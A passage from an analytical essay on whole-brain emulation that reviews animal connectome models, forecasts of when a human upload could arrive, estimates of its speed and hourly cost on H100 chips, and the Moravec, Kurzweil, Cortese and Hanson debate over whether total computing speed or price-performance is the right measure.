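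The reply works, but neuroscientists would have to find that level, and brains, unlike computers, were not designed to have one. Modellers can look for it by adding detail to models of small animals until the models behave like the animals. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, proposes starting with the worm and mapping its molecules as well as its wiring. Some of Mandelbaum's argument concerns conscious experience, which the upload route doesn't need. The part about chemistry still applies, because an emulated researcher would have to learn, and learning depends on chemistry. Cortese's premise holds in a weaker form, since a project would need a very good theory of neurons but not a theory of minds.

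### What animal models have achieved

The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons's guide. Recording shares are the best that researchers have achieved with single neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, for about ten worms | 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading continues | 70–80% |
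| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete, for both sexes | 1% |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre (0.2%) | 1–2% |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | close to 0% |

Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* counts more than 25 years of attempts to simulate it. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, links a simulated nervous system to a simulated body that wriggles towards a chemical. Its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, and it doesn't reproduce any particular worm. Schons calls the behaviour of such models limited and often inaccurate. He blames a shortage of recordings, because a crawling worm twists too much for current software to track its neurons. That is a fair explanation of the delay, and it confirms that a complete wiring map is not enough to simulate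 the worm.

**Fruit fly.** Shiu's team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and after a few connections the activity reached MN9, a neuron that makes the fly extend its proboscis (feeding tube). The model also predicted which neurons along the way would matter, and the team tested those predictions by using light to activate the same cells in living flies. Some predictions held and some failed, according to an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). This is the best evidence so far that wiring can predict behaviour, since the team adjusted only one constant. The model covers feeding and grooming, but not flight, courtship or learning.

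In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu now leads engineering, connected the model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The virtual insect walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds the program converts events such as touching sugar into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model and reads the output of a handful of neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000. These readings steer separate controllers that programmers had trained to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects actions such as turning. Simulated vision has almost no influence on what the fly does, and learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing.

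The walking is weak evidence that the brain model is right. Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and successfully trained the combination to walk using machine learning, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggested checking such models by replacing the real wiring with random connections and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly was not a full copy of a real fly.

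In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a larger map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). Within days, programmers had connected it to video games such as *Doom*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring. But the map of the nerve cord could help modellers, because the cord carries the signals between brain and body that Eon had to approximate.

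Mineault also gives a reason not to expect results in flies to carry over to people. Fly brains differ little from one another, and their wiring largely determines what flies do. Learning shapes the mammalian cortex (the brain's outer layer) much more, so a model that ignores learning would miss more in a person than in a fly.

The zebrafish larva may be the best animal for studying translation, because its brain is small and transparent enough to record while it works. Researchers at Janelia, Harvard and Google recorded one fish's neurons as it behaved, then mapped the same fish's wiring. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes this as the first time both have been done for a whole vertebrate brain. Modellers can use such data to predict activity from wiring, then check the predictions against the recording. Existing fish models do much less. The best known, simZFish, has a body and reproduces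 how a larva swims to keep up with a moving scene.

The Allen Institute and Japanese partners have simulated a mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections. Nobody has mapped the wiring of more than a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, so most of the model's connections have to be informed guesses. The model may be useful for studying how seizures spread, but it doesn't contain anything a mouse has learned. Futurism reports that Eon has named a mouse brain as its next target.

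### Enough hardware is not enough

Cortese's first premise was that supercomputers had already reached the speed of a human brain. Even if they had, that doesn't mean anyone can emulate a brain. Schons estimates that a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. A worm has 302, so hardware for a simple worm model has existed for about forty years.

The same problem appears at human scale. In 2024, as a test of computing, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real-time speed. They based the wiring on an MRI scan of one of the researchers, but MRI is far too coarse to show a single neuron. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the number a real neuron has.

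Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned this into a forecast. A Monte Carlo model picks values for uncertain quantities at random, works out the result, and repeats the process many times to see how the results spread. In each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is in place:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

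1. **Hardware.** The model draws a level of detail, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, and works out how much computing it needs. It draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then extends past trends in computing prices along a curve that eventually flattens, and finds the year when the budget buys enough.
2. **Scanning.** Serious work begins at a random date within 30 years and takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
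3. **Neuroscience.** Work on interpreting scans begins on the same date, but its duration varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The median date for emulating a human brain was 2064. A quarter of the successful runs reached emulation by 2053 and three-quarters by 2080, but only 2.4% did so before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

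People often misreport Sandberg's median date for emulation. Mandelbaum, for example, takes it to mean a 50% chance of emulation by 2064. But 2064 is the median only for runs in which emulation arrived, and in 20% of runs hardware never became good enough. Across all runs, the chance by 2064 is 40%, and it reaches 50% sometime between 2064 and 2080. When Sandberg used a different set of computing data, the median was five years earlier, 2059, but 51% of runs never succeeded, so the chance across all runs never reaches 50%.

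Sandberg warned that the results mostly reflect his own guesses, and that nobody could really estimate how long the neuroscience would take. His ceiling of $1 billion also looks low now that AI companies spend far more on computers. A higher ceiling would bring the hardware date forward and make neuroscience the last requirement to be met in more of the model's runs. The model's rule that emulation must wait for the last of its three requirements is the part most worth keeping. If each requirement independently had an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be only one in eight.

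### Current forecasts

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast. He thinks researchers could accurately emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. If they succeed, he optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years.

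Even the optimistic date depends on several things going well. A mouse map that takes 10 to 15 years would leave little of the 2030s for building the emulation. The human budget is also lower than Schons's figure of $100 billion for a first wiring map at current prices, so scanning has to get several times cheaper. He expects the first human emulation to be generic because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. An emulation that can do research would therefore probably come later.

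Neuroscientists as a group are more cautious. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston of Monash University and colleagues surveyed 312 of them. Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* reported that on average they gave a 40% chance that anyone will ever emulate a human brain. Their median dates for emulation were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for people. They expect a worm emulation later than Schons expects a fly emulation, which suggests they were using a stricter standard or had less confidence in new methods. Probably few of them have built an emulation, since Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on the problem.

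Counting from the end of 2026, U is therefore about 22 years using Schons's optimistic date, 42 to 72 years if that date slips by as much as he allows, and nearly a century using the survey's median. More money could shorten the wait. All the forecasts assume a field roughly as small as today's, and nobody has spent on emulation at the rate companies spend on AI.

Better AI could shorten it too, particularly for tracing and for fitting models to data. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much, because much of it consists of handling tissue, and chemistry sets the pace of that work. AGI would not remove that limit. To measure how synapses change, researchers would probably have to grow neurons in dishes, and the cells take months to mature. They would also want to scan and run at least one whole mouse brain before destroying a human one. Preparing a human brain takes several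 weeks however many machines are available, and scanning it in three months instead of a year would take about 64,000 of the fast microscopes, which don't yet exist.

Most of these steps have to be done in sequence. Together they would take about six months if everything works the first time and the project spends around $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year is more likely. So if AGI comes first, U is at least N plus several months.

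## How fast an upload would run and what it would cost

An upload that arrives before AGI is useful only if it can think fast or run in many copies, and both take hardware. Cortese assumed that it would think a million times faster than a living person. According to a detailed estimate from 2026, it could think about five times faster, and each hour of thought would cost $8,000 or more. Both figures are uncertain, but the 2026 estimate is much better reasoned.

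### Signal speed is not thinking speed

In his essay for the Lifeboat Foundation, Cortese starts from an estimate that signals travel about a million times faster in electronic computers than between neurons. He then treats signal speed as the speed of subjective time.

His conversions into years match neither that rate nor one another.

| Clock time | Cortese's figure | A million times as long |
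|---|---|---|
| Hour | 250 years | 114 years |
| Day | 6,000 years | 2,700 years |
| Week | 1,750 years | 19,000 years |
| Month | 75,000 years | 82,000 years |

His figure for a week, 1,750 years, is smaller than his figure for a day. He probably multiplied his hourly figure of 250 years by seven instead of the daily one. The hourly figure is also too high. He took it from Yudkowsky's remark that such a mind would live through all of history since Socrates every 18 hours, but Socrates lived about 2,400 years ago, which works out to roughly 130 years per hour.

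The bigger mistake is the step from signals to thought. A computer running a brain model doesn't send one electrical signal for each nerve pulse. It calculates what every neuron and synapse does next, and when a single neuron fires, updating the 2,000 or so synapses it feeds takes about 200,000 operations even by an efficient method. The speed of the upload therefore depends on how much arithmetic the computer can do:

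speed-up = computing speed available ÷ computing speed needed to run at human speed

Cortese accepted Kurzweil's estimate that a brain needs 20 petaFLOP/s. On that estimate, an upload running on a 20-petaFLOP/s supercomputer would think as fast as a person, and it would need a million such machines to think a million times faster. Moravec's actual estimate was about 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second), a thousand times the figure Cortese attributes to him. On Moravec's estimate, the same supercomputer would run the upload about 200 times faster than a person, if one instruction counts as one operation. The speed-up on a given computer depends on how much computation the brain needs, not on signal speed.

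In a comment on 19 June 2013, a reader named Lloyd Cloer objected that a supercomputer able to emulate a brain would at first be just as fast as a person, and would get faster as computers improved. Two days later another reader, p1esk, pointed out that signal speed isn't the same as processing speed, and that circuit designers find it hard to speed up something they don't understand.

People make the same mistake about AI when they judge its thinking speed by a chip's clock speed, according to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. The clock of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. But fetching a number from even the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and multiplying two large tables of numbers, the basic step in a language model, takes at least 100,000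 ticks if the chip is to work efficiently. A model that does 200 of these multiplications in sequence for each word or part of a word can therefore produce at most about 50 a second, which isn't far from human reading speed.

Signal speed limits how fast an upload could run. Hardware the size of a brain could run an upload a million times faster than a brain if its signals traveled a million times faster and nothing else slowed it down. But real computers are much larger than a brain and spend most of their time on arithmetic and moving data.

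### How many chips a detailed model needs

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the user djbinder on 28 April 2026, works out step by step what hardware an upload would need. It starts from a model in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues that divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates the voltage in each. The model's synapses grow briefly stronger or weaker with use. The computer updates the whole model 10,000 times per simulated second.

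- **Neurons:** 86 billion × 3.45 million FLOP/s each = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- **Synapses:** 170 trillion × 80,000 FLOP/s each = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it.

Nvidia's H100 AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only on special circuits for multiplying dense tables of numbers, and brain models are too irregular to use those circuits. The H100's ordinary circuits manage 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the model needs about 209,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues compared the same model with Colossus, a computing cluster owned by the AI company xAI, using a figure of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the cluster, which is seven times what the model needs. But djbinder points out that this figure counts the special circuits. Colossus's ordinary circuits would supply only about half of what the model needs.

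Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. If the computer reads 16 bytes for every synapse 10,000 times a second, it has to move 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory, so the upload would need nine million chips. Even if clever organisation cut the traffic to a tenth, it would still need 900,000 chips.

Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9% of updates nothing has happened at the synapse. Between pulses its state follows a known curve. The current it delivers, for instance, fades as

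I(t) = I₀ e^(−t/τ)

where I₀ is the current just after the last pulse and τ is how quickly it fades. The computer can therefore leave a synapse alone until the next pulse arrives and then work out its state in one calculation of about 100 operations. At one pulse a second, that replaces 80,000 operations with 100, a saving of 800 times. At three pulses a second the saving is about 270 times.

The saving for the whole brain is much smaller. GPUs are slow at fetching data scattered across memory, so these updates take about three times longer than they would if only the number of operations mattered. Pulses also have to travel between chips. And the neurons' own equations still need an update at every step, so the total can't fall below 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Given these limits, djbinder expects a saving of 10 to 50 times.

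The starting model leaves out the long-term changes in synapses that learning requires, so djbinder doubles the arithmetic and the memory to include them. Storing each number in half the usual number of bits then doubles each chip's speed and cuts the memory from about 5 petabytes to 3.5.

Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer can ignore a quiet synapse for a while but still has to store it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 of them (djbinder rounds this to 40,000), far more than the arithmetic would need.

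The only way to reduce that number much further is to delete synapses. Most synapses are weak, and djbinder suggests removing the weakest 50% to 90%. Two of djbinder's three cases, including the central one, depend on removing them. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works afterwards, let alone that a person would keep their skills.

| Case | Saving from skipped updates | Synapses deleted | Memory | H100s | Rent per clock hour |
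|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 10 times | None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central | 25 times | Moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Optimistic | 50 times | Large share | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

A project that copied a brain blindly couldn't safely delete any synapses, because it wouldn't know which ones mattered. So the "pessimistic" case is the realistic one for Cortese's plan.

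### Why the speed-up stops near five

The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time. All the chips must finish each step before any starts the next, because a neuron on one chip may have just sent a signal to a neuron on another. To run at N times human speed, the machine must finish each step in 100/N microseconds.

In the central case, each of the 20,000 chips holds about 4.3 million neurons. Updating one neuron takes 345 operations per step, so a chip doing 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on half-precision numbers needs about 11 microseconds to update all its neurons once. That doesn't include the time for synapses or messages.

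| Speed | Time for each step | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 microseconds | Nothing |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | Neurons take 11, leaving 9 for synapses and messages |
| 10 times | 10 microseconds | Neurons alone take 11 |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | One message and its reply take about this long |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001 microseconds | An H100's clock ticks once in this time only if it runs nearly six times faster |

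At Cortese's speed, shown in the bottom row, the computer would have to update an entire brain in less than a fifth of one tick of the chip's clock.

More chips would help a little, because each would have fewer neurons to update. If n is the number of chips and c is the time in microseconds that synapses and messages take, then

speed-up = 100 ÷ (11 × 20,000/n + c)

If c, the time taken by messages between chips, stays at 9 microseconds, doubling the chips to 40,000 raises the speed-up from 5 to about 7, and using 200,000 raises it to about 10. No number of chips can raise it above about 11. If engineers cut c to 1 microsecond, the limit would be 100. This is an example of Amdahl's law, because adding processors doesn't speed up the messages between chips.

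The rule that every chip must wait for every other is stricter than necessary. By one commenter's figures under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a pulse takes about 3.5 milliseconds, or 35 steps of the model, to travel along the optic nerve. Chips that hold distant parts of the brain could therefore exchange messages less often, but most connections are between neighbouring neurons, which don't allow the same delay.

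### The cost of an hour's thought

At $2 an hour for each H100, the price djbinder assumes, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 per clock hour. An upload running at human speed therefore costs $40,000 per hour of thought. At five times human speed, it does five hours of thinking per clock hour on the same chips, so the cost falls to $8,000 per hour of thought. Running faster, up to five times human speed, doesn't add to the rental bill because the project needs all the chips anyway to hold the synapses.

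The cheapest and most expensive cases in the table widen the range to between $4,000 and $80,000. The cost is also proportional to the rental price, and it doesn't include the billions of dollars that scanning the brain would take.

A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour by djbinder's estimate, so the upload would cost 40 to 200 times as much. AI models cost even less than the worker. A working year of 2,000 hours of thought would cost between $16 million and $80 million for the upload. Few researchers are worth that much, though a project might pay it for one who could do something nobody else could.

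The supply of chips is also limited. Djbinder uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If all of them ran uploads, they could run 2,000. One per cent of the chips could run 20.

### Checking the estimate

Djbinder used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for both calculations and writing. The appendices, including the one on computing requirements, are credited to Claude in their heading. The starting figures for neurons and synapses come from the data behind the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, but Claude calculated most of the savings after that. The figure of 100 operations per pulse comes from adding up the steps listed in the appendix, not from a published source. No published test covers sending pulses between tens of thousands of GPUs.

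According to Schons's guide to the report, a model neuron with its synapses usually needs 1 to 10 million operations a second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. The memory estimate of 3.5 petabytes is within that range, at about 41 kilobytes per neuron. The computing estimate starts far above the range, at about 160 million operations a second per neuron, but djbinder's savings bring it down to about 7 million. This agreement is weak support at best, because the ranges are wide and Schons describes the needs per neuron as open-ended.

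The appendix counts the saving from shorter numbers twice. Shorter numbers let a chip do more operations per second, but they don't reduce the number of operations the brain model needs. The appendix both halves the operations and doubles the chip's speed, so its central case requires about 5,000 chips for arithmetic. Counting the saving once gives about 10,000.

Memory still requires 20,000 chips, so the rent doesn't change. But the chips would then have only enough arithmetic capacity to run at about twice human speed, and an hour of thought would cost about $20,000. A separate tally in the same appendix leaves out long-term learning and comes to a much lower total. That total would still allow five times human speed, but this figure is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction.

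Actual simulations have been far slower. Fudan University's 2024 simulation of simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs ran at 1/120 of human speed. Schons attributes the slowness to the connections between the GPUs, which supports the claim that communication limits speed. Reaching five times human speed would require a 600-fold speedup. In the central case, djbinder expects this speedup with fewer than one and a half times as many chips, even though the neurons are more complicated. Better chips and skipping idle synapses may close some of the gap, but nobody has demonstrated those gains at this scale.

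Simulations with more biological detail are much smaller. The mouse cortex that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer had nearly 10 million neurons, and the Blue Brain Project published a 4.2-million-neuron model of part of a rat's brain. A modern laptop can comfortably simulate an insect-sized brain. A brain small enough to fit on a single machine avoids the delays between chips that slow a human-sized one.

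### Ways an upload could be faster or cheaper

A simpler neuron model might be good enough. A neuron with several compartments takes roughly 100 times as much computing as a single-point neuron, and neuroscientists haven't settled which an upload needs. If single-point neurons are enough, the 11 microseconds of neuron arithmetic would drop to almost zero. Synapses and messages would still take 9 microseconds, so the upload could run at about 11 times human speed, for about $3,600 per hour of thought. The number of chips wouldn't fall, because simpler neurons have just as many synapses to store.

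The true requirement could also be much higher. Sotala reports that the 2008 roadmap's most likely range is 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and the model behind djbinder's estimate is near the bottom of that range. An upload whose chemistry had to be modelled in detail could be too expensive to run.

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on how much computing the brain does, gives a far lower estimate. His median is roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, according to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. About 15 H100s could do that on their ordinary circuits for $30 an hour, which is less than djbinder's knowledge worker costs.

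But Carlsmith's number estimates the compute needed to match what the brain can do, while an upload has to copy how a particular brain does it. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory between them, about 1/3,000 of what a detailed upload would need for its synapses. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that this shortfall needn't matter for AGI, because the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of incompressible learned information. That would fit in 12.5 gigabytes, and the post concludes that a gaming GPU would probably be enough for AGI at human speed.

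If that is right, it helps the direct route most, because someone designing AGI can choose an efficient way to store knowledge. People copying a brain without understanding it have to store every synapse, since they can't tell which 100 billion bits to keep. Cortese's blind replication avoids having to find out how a mind works, but it produces a program that runs very inefficiently. The low estimates of the brain's computing needs therefore don't apply to the kind of upload he had in mind.

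A project might get around this by running the expensive upload and training a cheaper, ordinary neural network to imitate it. Djbinder thinks the network could imitate the next few seconds of someone's behaviour but doubts that it would capture how their thoughts and beliefs change over months or years. To gather examples of those changes, the project might have to run the upload for years of subjective time. An imitation that was accurate for only a few seconds would be of little use for research.

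Purpose-built chips could run an upload much faster. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a neural network its own multiplying circuit, so that all the connections can be processed at once. The engineer calculated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain. A network with 175 billion connections would need as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s. A human brain has nearly a thousand times as many connections, so at the same rate it would need as much silicon as about 300 million H100s, more than seven times the forecast world stock for the end of 2026. The true figure would be higher still, because simulating a synapse realistically takes more than one multiplication per pulse.

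Another commenter objected that light would be too slow. A single chip with 10¹⁵ of these circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and the time a signal takes to cross it would limit the chip to about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer replied that designers would use thousands of smaller chips with optical links, and pass work between them as on an assembly line. An assembly line raises total output, but it doesn't shorten the wait when one part of a brain can't continue until it receives a signal from another. The engineer also expected that nobody would build such a machine, because slower systems that share their circuits get more value out of the same silicon.

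Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, is much more optimistic about fast uploads. He expects the cost of running an upload to be proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed, so an hour of thought would cost the same however quickly the upload did it. He expects a typical upload to run at a thousand times human speed. He describes a future in which uploads are cheap and run on highly parallel, purpose-built hardware.

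On H100s, a project that slowed its upload to a tenth of human speed would still need enough memory for every synapse. Each hour of the upload's thought would therefore cost ten times as much, unless the project moved it to cheaper, slower memory. Above about five times human speed, communication between chips starts to limit how fast the upload can run.

Better hardware may remove both problems, but the upload would still need far more of it to think faster. If an upload needs 20,000 H100s to run at human speed, then by Hanson's rule it would need 20 million to run a thousand times faster. That is half the forecast world stock, and it would cost $40 million per clock hour. A millionfold speed-up would take 20 billion H100s, and a week of it would cost about $6.7 trillion.

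## Which hardware measure to use: total speed or price-performance

Several companies already own enough chips to run an upload that needs 20,000 H100s, but at $40,000 an hour, none would save money by replacing a researcher with an upload. A forecaster who judges by the size of the largest computers would therefore count the hardware as ready, while one who judges by price would expect to wait more than a decade. Cortese argued for using size, against Moravec and Kurzweil, who forecast human-level machines by estimating when enough computing power would become cheap.

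### What Moravec and Kurzweil calculated

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, scaled up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

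1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

Cortese cites this article for his figure of 100,000 MIPS as the brain's requirement, but the article uses 100,000 as the ratio of brain to retina and as the speed in MIPS that Moravec expected a single chip to reach about ten years later. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) also gives 100 million MIPS for the brain. The mistake works against Cortese, because if a brain needed only 100,000 MIPS, then on Moravec's forecast one chip would have been enough several years before 2013, without a supercomputer.

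A bigger problem is that Cortese took thresholds that Moravec and Kurzweil had worked out for the direct route and applied them to the upload route. Moravec estimated the computing power needed for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His estimate allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ calculations per second, half the figure Cortese gives, for a machine that matches what the brain can do, but about 10¹⁹ for uploading a particular person neuron by neuron. The higher figure is close to the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of the detailed model that djbinder started from, and 500 times what a 20-petaFLOP/s supercomputer can do.

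Both men then asked when that much computing would cost about $1,000. Moravec expected supercomputers to pass 100 million MIPS by about 2008, but he thought it would make no economic sense to use a $20 million machine as one artificial human while real people cost less. He expected home computers to be powerful enough before 2030. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy his 10¹⁶ by about 2020, and the software to follow about ten years later.

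Chip prices allow a rough check of both forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000 and finds that Nvidia's newer GB300 gives 2.33 times as much performance per dollar. That means $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at the end of 2025, not counting the rest of the server. If one operation counts as one instruction, chips had almost reached Moravec's mark, and his forecast was good. Kurzweil's mark was still about 110 times higher, five years after the date he forecast.

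### Cortese's case for total speed

In his essay for the Lifeboat Foundation, Cortese says that forecasts based on price-performance have a "lurking assumption" that an intelligence explosion won't matter much unless the average person can afford the machines. He replies that one rich person's upload could set off an explosion long before the same computing power costs $1,000.

The accusation doesn't quite fit either man. Kurzweil dates the singularity, his term for the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life, to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, reconstructs how he got there. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. He also expected the world to be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing by then, so each year's new machines would provide

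10¹⁷ × (10¹² ÷ 10³) = 10²⁶ calculations per second,

about as much as ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. By the mid-2040s, he expected the total to be a billion times larger. This calculation needs a very large number of machines, but it makes no difference whether households or a few companies own them.

Moravec used price because experience had taught him that nobody would pay for an expensive machine. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he started with a measure close to Cortese's. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme could match the brain by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, within about ten years and for a few billion dollars. No such project appeared. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for a supercomputer in 20 years, and by the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he began forecasting when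 a cheap computer would be fast enough.

A typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because research groups bought cheaper computers as prices fell, not faster ones. In replies to commentators on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec added that all the money spent on AI over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer. Chess was an exception because it brought IBM so much publicity that the company built Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For chess only, the machine was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, thousands of times what an ordinary AI program had at the time.

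Cortese's wealthy individual would be doing what IBM did, and such spending is much more plausible now than it was in 1998. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at $35 billion. Companies run AI on some of the world's most powerful computers because they expect it to do far more than one person's work.

Whether anyone would do this for an upload depends on the same question. Cortese would answer Moravec that his upload is worth far more than one human because it thinks a million times faster. On hardware that rents for $40,000 an hour, it would cost 4 cents per hour of thought, so on its first day it would meet Moravec's condition of being cheaper than a person. At five times human speed, it would cost $8,000 per hour of thought, and Moravec's objection still applies. Cortese's case for total speed therefore depends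 on his claim that the upload would think a million times faster than a human, which was wrong.

### Miller's first upload and Hanson's market

*Billion Dollar Bots*, James Miller's post of 22 November 2008 in that year's debate, is about the first upload. Miller imagined a group with $300 million to spend on hardware. Buying a computer at that price would be wasteful if the group needed it only long enough to prove that its upload works. He estimated that if 1,000 hours were enough, the group could rent about $3 billion worth of other people's hardware at off-peak times.

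His arithmetic still works. At $2 an hour per chip, $300 million rents 150,000 H100s for 1,000 hours. Buying those chips at $26,000 each would cost $3.9 billion. On djbinder's central estimate, a project would need 20,000 chips, which Miller's budget could rent for 7,500 hours.

Miller's first upload would do very little work for its cost. In 1,000 hours at a tenth of human speed, the pace he expected, it would think for 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, at $3 million an hour. Miller still expected firms and rich individuals to try, even if they would lose a lot of money, because the first group to succeed would be sure of a place in the history books. He also thought that once people had seen one upload work, they would expect falling computer prices to make uploads cheap within their lifetimes, and governments would spend trillions to get there first. Hanson objected that Miller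 was assuming people would behave as if they were in a total war, and that there need not be a race at all.

Hanson's scenario, in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, starts where Miller's ends. An upload that costs more than any human wage is of little direct use, he wrote, so after the first success the leading project's main task would be to make it cheaper. Sales would begin when the cost fell well below the wages of some profession whose members were available to scan, with those wages adjusted for the upload's speed.

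Under this rule, uploads would enter the best-paid work first. An upload that costs $40,000 per hour of thought has to become 20 times cheaper to compete with a specialist who earns $2,000 an hour, and 200 times cheaper to compete with a researcher who earns $200. Hanson's condition is much like Moravec's, but Hanson stated it as a wage, which is easier to use than Moravec's $1,000 because an employer can compare a wage directly with the rent on the chips.

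### What each measure can answer

Price-performance and total speed are two parts of one calculation. Let p be the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, B a project's hardware budget in dollars, and C the speed that an upload needs to think as fast as a person. The project's total speed is p × B, and the number of uploads it can run is

n = pB/C

A first upload can run as soon as n reaches 1 for the richest project willing to try. The relevant measure here is total speed, because a large enough budget can make up for expensive chips.

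The budget, B, doesn't affect whether uploads pay, because the hardware for each one costs C/p. A project that spends ten times as much gets ten times as many uploads, but each costs the same. The cost falls below a wage only if price-performance improves or C shrinks. Once it does, B matters again because it sets how many uploads there will be.

The time between the two dates depends on how much more the richest project would spend on one upload than an ordinary employer would:

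gap in years = D × log₂(richest project's budget ÷ employer's budget)

where D is the time price-performance takes to double. If a government would spend $1 billion on the hardware for one upload and an employer would spend $1 million, the ratio is 1,000, or about ten doublings. With D at 1.7 years, the first upload could run 17 years before it paid.

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated that a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations per second. It predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a personal computer about 20 years later. The first date was right. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second, according to Moravec. But by then he had raised his estimate tenfold, and nobody had the software to make such a machine think. So forecasters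 could infer very little about when human-level AI would come from a computer reaching the necessary total speed.

### How far apart the dates are

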